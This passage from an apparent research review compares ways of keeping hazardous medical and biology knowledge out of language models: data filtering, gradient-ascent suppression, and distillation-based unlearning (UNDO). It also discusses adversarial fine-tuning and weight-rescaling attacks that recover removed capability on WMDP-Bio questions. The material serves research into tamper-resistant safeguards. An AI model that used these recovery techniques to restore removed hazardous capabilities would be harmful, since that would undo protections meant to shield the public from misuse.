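Filtering withholds the target material but does nothing to counter what the model works out from the remaining text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore also used some of the removed documents as negative examples. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting that text.

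They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For each model, the attacker used the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest. The table shows the results in millions of tokens, averaged over three runs.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
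|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, DETER took just over 20 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as document filtering did. It had little effect on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did.

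The ratio is large, but both amounts are small. A tenth of a million tokens is about the length of a novel, and 2.09 million is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. A novel's worth of papers is too little to teach a model medicine, but it can teach the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which may account for much of the recovery on this measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about 16 million tokens and tested the models on medical questions, DETER still did better than document filtering, but token filtering had caught up with DETER.

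One of Glarou and Jaggi's smaller experiments shows again that a model's state before an attack can be misleading. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they shared the averages in a model with 224 million weights, its loss on medical papers rose about three times as far above the unfiltered level as it did with separate averages. The model seemed to have forgotten far more, yet it recovered with about a quarter less fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also ruined its knowledge of biology.

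The scaling trend is encouraging but is based on only four model sizes, each pretrained once. It may not continue in larger models or hold for hazardous subjects. A related approach steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during pretraining, so that the developer can later delete those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this approach preserved other abilities better than filtering did and resisted adversarial fine-tuning, but made training less efficient.

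### Copying only the outputs

Filtering and suppression both have to happen during pretraining, so they can't help a developer whose model already has the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose using distillation to move the model's useful behaviour into a new network. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

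They first asked whether perfectly unlearning something in the outputs would be enough to stop a model from relearning it quickly. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a student with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. This student learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher.

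All three models gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from their weights. The bilingual model's weights still held some information about Korean that no longer showed in its outputs. A student that starts from random weights can't inherit that information, because it is trained only on the outputs.

This suggests that developers could unlearn the knowledge in the usual way, which may only hide it, and then distil the result into a fresh network. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. In every case the student relearned the knowledge more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had worked poorly on the teacher, as in an arithmetic test where RMU left it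 with some ability to multiply and divide and damaged its addition and subtraction.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's weights to

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. With α = 0, the student is simply the unlearned model. With α = 1 and β = 1, it is a new network. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. Siddiqui and colleagues used a similar mixture of noise and repair on image classifiers, but they repaired the network with the retain set instead of a teacher's outputs.

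More damage gave more protection but took longer to repair. In the Korean test, protection rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In the arithmetic test, α had to be at least 0.55 to improve protection meaningfully. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the teacher has already unlearned the subject and its outputs on the unlabelled text reveal little about it.

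This trade-off is less clear in a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion weights, using α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrank every weight by a quarter. Relearning of WMDP became slower in all their tests, but the MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A large developer could afford a longer repair, particularly if it already distils its models to make them cheaper to run.

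### Rescaling a filtered model

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues made the most direct challenge to filtering by attacking the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content*. They multiplied the query weights in every layer by α and divided the key weights by α, which leaves the model's output unchanged. They also tried this rescaling on BERT-Tiny. With α = 8, the effective learning rate becomes 64 times lower for the queries and 64 times higher for the keys.

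They then trained all the weights on 1,173 questions from WMDP-Bio and kept 100 others for testing. Each attack made one pass through the training questions, which took 293 steps. The table gives averages over three runs that differed only in the order of the questions.

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to first reach 60% on training questions |
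|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (no change) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 (no change) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of it on the held-out ones. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it slower to train than the filtered one. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues describe the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* as "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

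The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because it compares a filtered model at α = 8 with an unfiltered model that was not sped up. An attacker can rescale either model, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. The unfiltered model might also train faster at α = 8. The slowed version matters less, because an attacker who recognised the rescaling could reverse it.

The remaining six-point gap on the held-out questions is hard to interpret because it is six questions out of 100, and a different set of questions could easily change it by that much. All three runs used the same 100 questions, so the spread between them doesn't capture this uncertainty.

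Every attack also used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate of 0.00025. A higher rate might have sped up the filtered model without any rescaling. Attackers are more likely to use AdamW, which responds less strongly to rescaling, so they may gain less from it.

The two studies also used different training material, with O'Brien and colleagues using scientific documents and Rosati and colleagues using questions from the test itself. Training on questions can teach a model to pick likely answers without teaching it much biology. O'Brien and colleagues had already suspected a similar effect, because manipulating the filtered models' internal activity raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without options. Some of the rapid recovery in the rescaling experiment may therefore come from better test-taking.

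### Why zero information doesn't guarantee slow learning

The mathematical argument in *Removing Information Content* is stronger than the experiment. It starts from the hope that if a model's weights contain no information about the dangerous data, an attacker will need a long time to put it there. Perfect filtering meets this condition, because when a developer removes a dataset before training, the weights can't depend on its contents and the mutual information between the two is zero.

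Rosati and colleagues answer with a simpler version of the two-weight toy model. It has a single weight, a, for the dangerous task and outputs a·x, where the right answer is again x. The weight has never been trained on the task and is still at a = 0, so the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 makes every answer right, as it did from (0, 1) in the earlier model. The same model can have other weights that are used for harmless tasks, and the attack doesn't change them.

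A guarantee based only on zero information would also have to cover this model, so it could never extend beyond one step. The model learns quickly because its input is already in a convenient form. A filtered language model may be in a similar position, since it knows a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry.

They built a more realistic version on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. They attached a new component that initially output zero for every text, then trained part of it to sort news stories into four categories. It passed 70% accuracy after a median of one step. When they scaled the signal entering that part down to 2%, it took 306 steps, and at 1.5% it did not reach 70% within 500 steps. In every case, the component's output contained exactly zero information about the text before training. The slow versions weren't secure either, because a higher learning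 rate would cancel the scaling exactly.

Weights can also retain harmful information without making it much faster to relearn. Suppose a single weight starts at zero and trains at a learning rate of 0.1 on one harmful example, whose answer is either 1 or −1. The weight moves to 0.1 or −0.1. Twenty harmless examples with the answer 0 then shrink it to about 0.012 or −0.012. Its sign still reveals the harmful answer with certainty. Yet an attacker who retrains the weight on that answer at the same learning rate needs 19 steps to bring the loss down to 0.01, the same number as for a weight that never trained on the example. Without the harmless examples, the attacker would need 18.

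This proves that a model can lack the information and still learn it quickly, so filtering alone can't guarantee that learning will be slow. It doesn't prove that real filtered models learn it quickly, and Rosati and colleagues accept in their discussion that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack.

O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the rescaling experiments, but their public position has become more cautious. When the University of Oxford announced *Deep Ignorance*, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This overstated the results, which showed slow learning under one set of attacks. In a post on the LessWrong forum in autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worried that the paper had been too optimistic.

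The post predicts that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will not keep working as models become more capable. It cites fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt as the reasons, and doesn't mention rescaling. In 2025, O'Brien thought that supplied text mattered little, because an attacker who could find the right documents could also read them. O'Brien now considers this a mistake, since AI agents give even skilled people a lot of help with work they already understand.
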